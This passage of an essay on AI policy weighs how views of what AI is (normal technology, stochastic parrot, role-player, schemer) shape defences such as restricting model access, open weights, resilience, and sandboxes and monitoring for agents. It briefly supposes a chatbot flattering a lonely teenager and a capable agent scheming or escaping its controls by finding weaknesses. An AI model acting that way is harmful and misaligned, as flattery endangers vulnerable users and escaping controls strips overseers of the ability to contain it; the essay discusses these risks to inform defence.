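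They also concede that their argument about slow adoption doesn't cover misuse. A bank may take years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out.

Governments restrict who can buy dynamite even though it has no goals, so calling AI a tool doesn't settle whether to restrict it. Someone could accept the whole normal technology view and still favour restricting a model if delaying wider access to its capabilities were useful enough. If downloadable models match the best restricted ones after about five months, restriction helps a hospital that can repair its software in three months but does little for one that needs a year. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this argument, since they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

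The other views don't determine which defences to use either. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to select and document their training text more carefully, which is a defence in the model, though they denied that models understand anything. If a chatbot plays roles, its developer can try to give it a better character and keep the worse ones away from useful tools. If a model is a cultural technology like print, the defences might include institutions such as libel law and peer review, but societies have also controlled print by licensing printers and banning books. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of more capable systems because they don't believe that any training or barrier would work.

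Beliefs about what AI is matter when the two kinds of defence conflict. Letting everyone download powerful models helps many defenders test their own systems, and it stops a few companies from controlling the technology. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Someone mainly worried about monopolies and authoritarian governments may accept that, but someone who expects a model to escape human control can't. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this tension inescapable and doubt a compromise would satisfy both sides. They think some measures, such as requiring companies to be more transparent, help in either case.

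Resilience also suits some harms better than others. A spam filter can block a fraudster's message before it reaches the victim, but there is no equivalent for a chatbot's reply to a lonely teenager. His family and doctor may help if they know about the conversations. Otherwise, the protection has to come from the product, through training the chatbot to flatter less, setting age limits or providing a way to put him in touch with a person.

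For agents, much of the protection belongs in the developer's systems around the model, such as sandboxes and monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor now think extra spending on these controls would achieve more than extra spending on alignment. This makes sense whether the agent is a parrot, an actor or a schemer, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't attack anyone over it. People who expect models to develop their own goals also worry that a capable enough system would escape its controls. But that depends on how good it is at finding weaknesses, and models are getting better at that whether or not they have their own goals.

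Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many organisations to act, and that the American government is bad at coordinating them. If 950 of a country's 1,000 hospitals repair a flaw in their software, an attacker can still target the other 50. If the country relies instead on keeping one model from the attacker, and a copy leaks before the hospitals have repaired anything, the attacker can target all 1,000.
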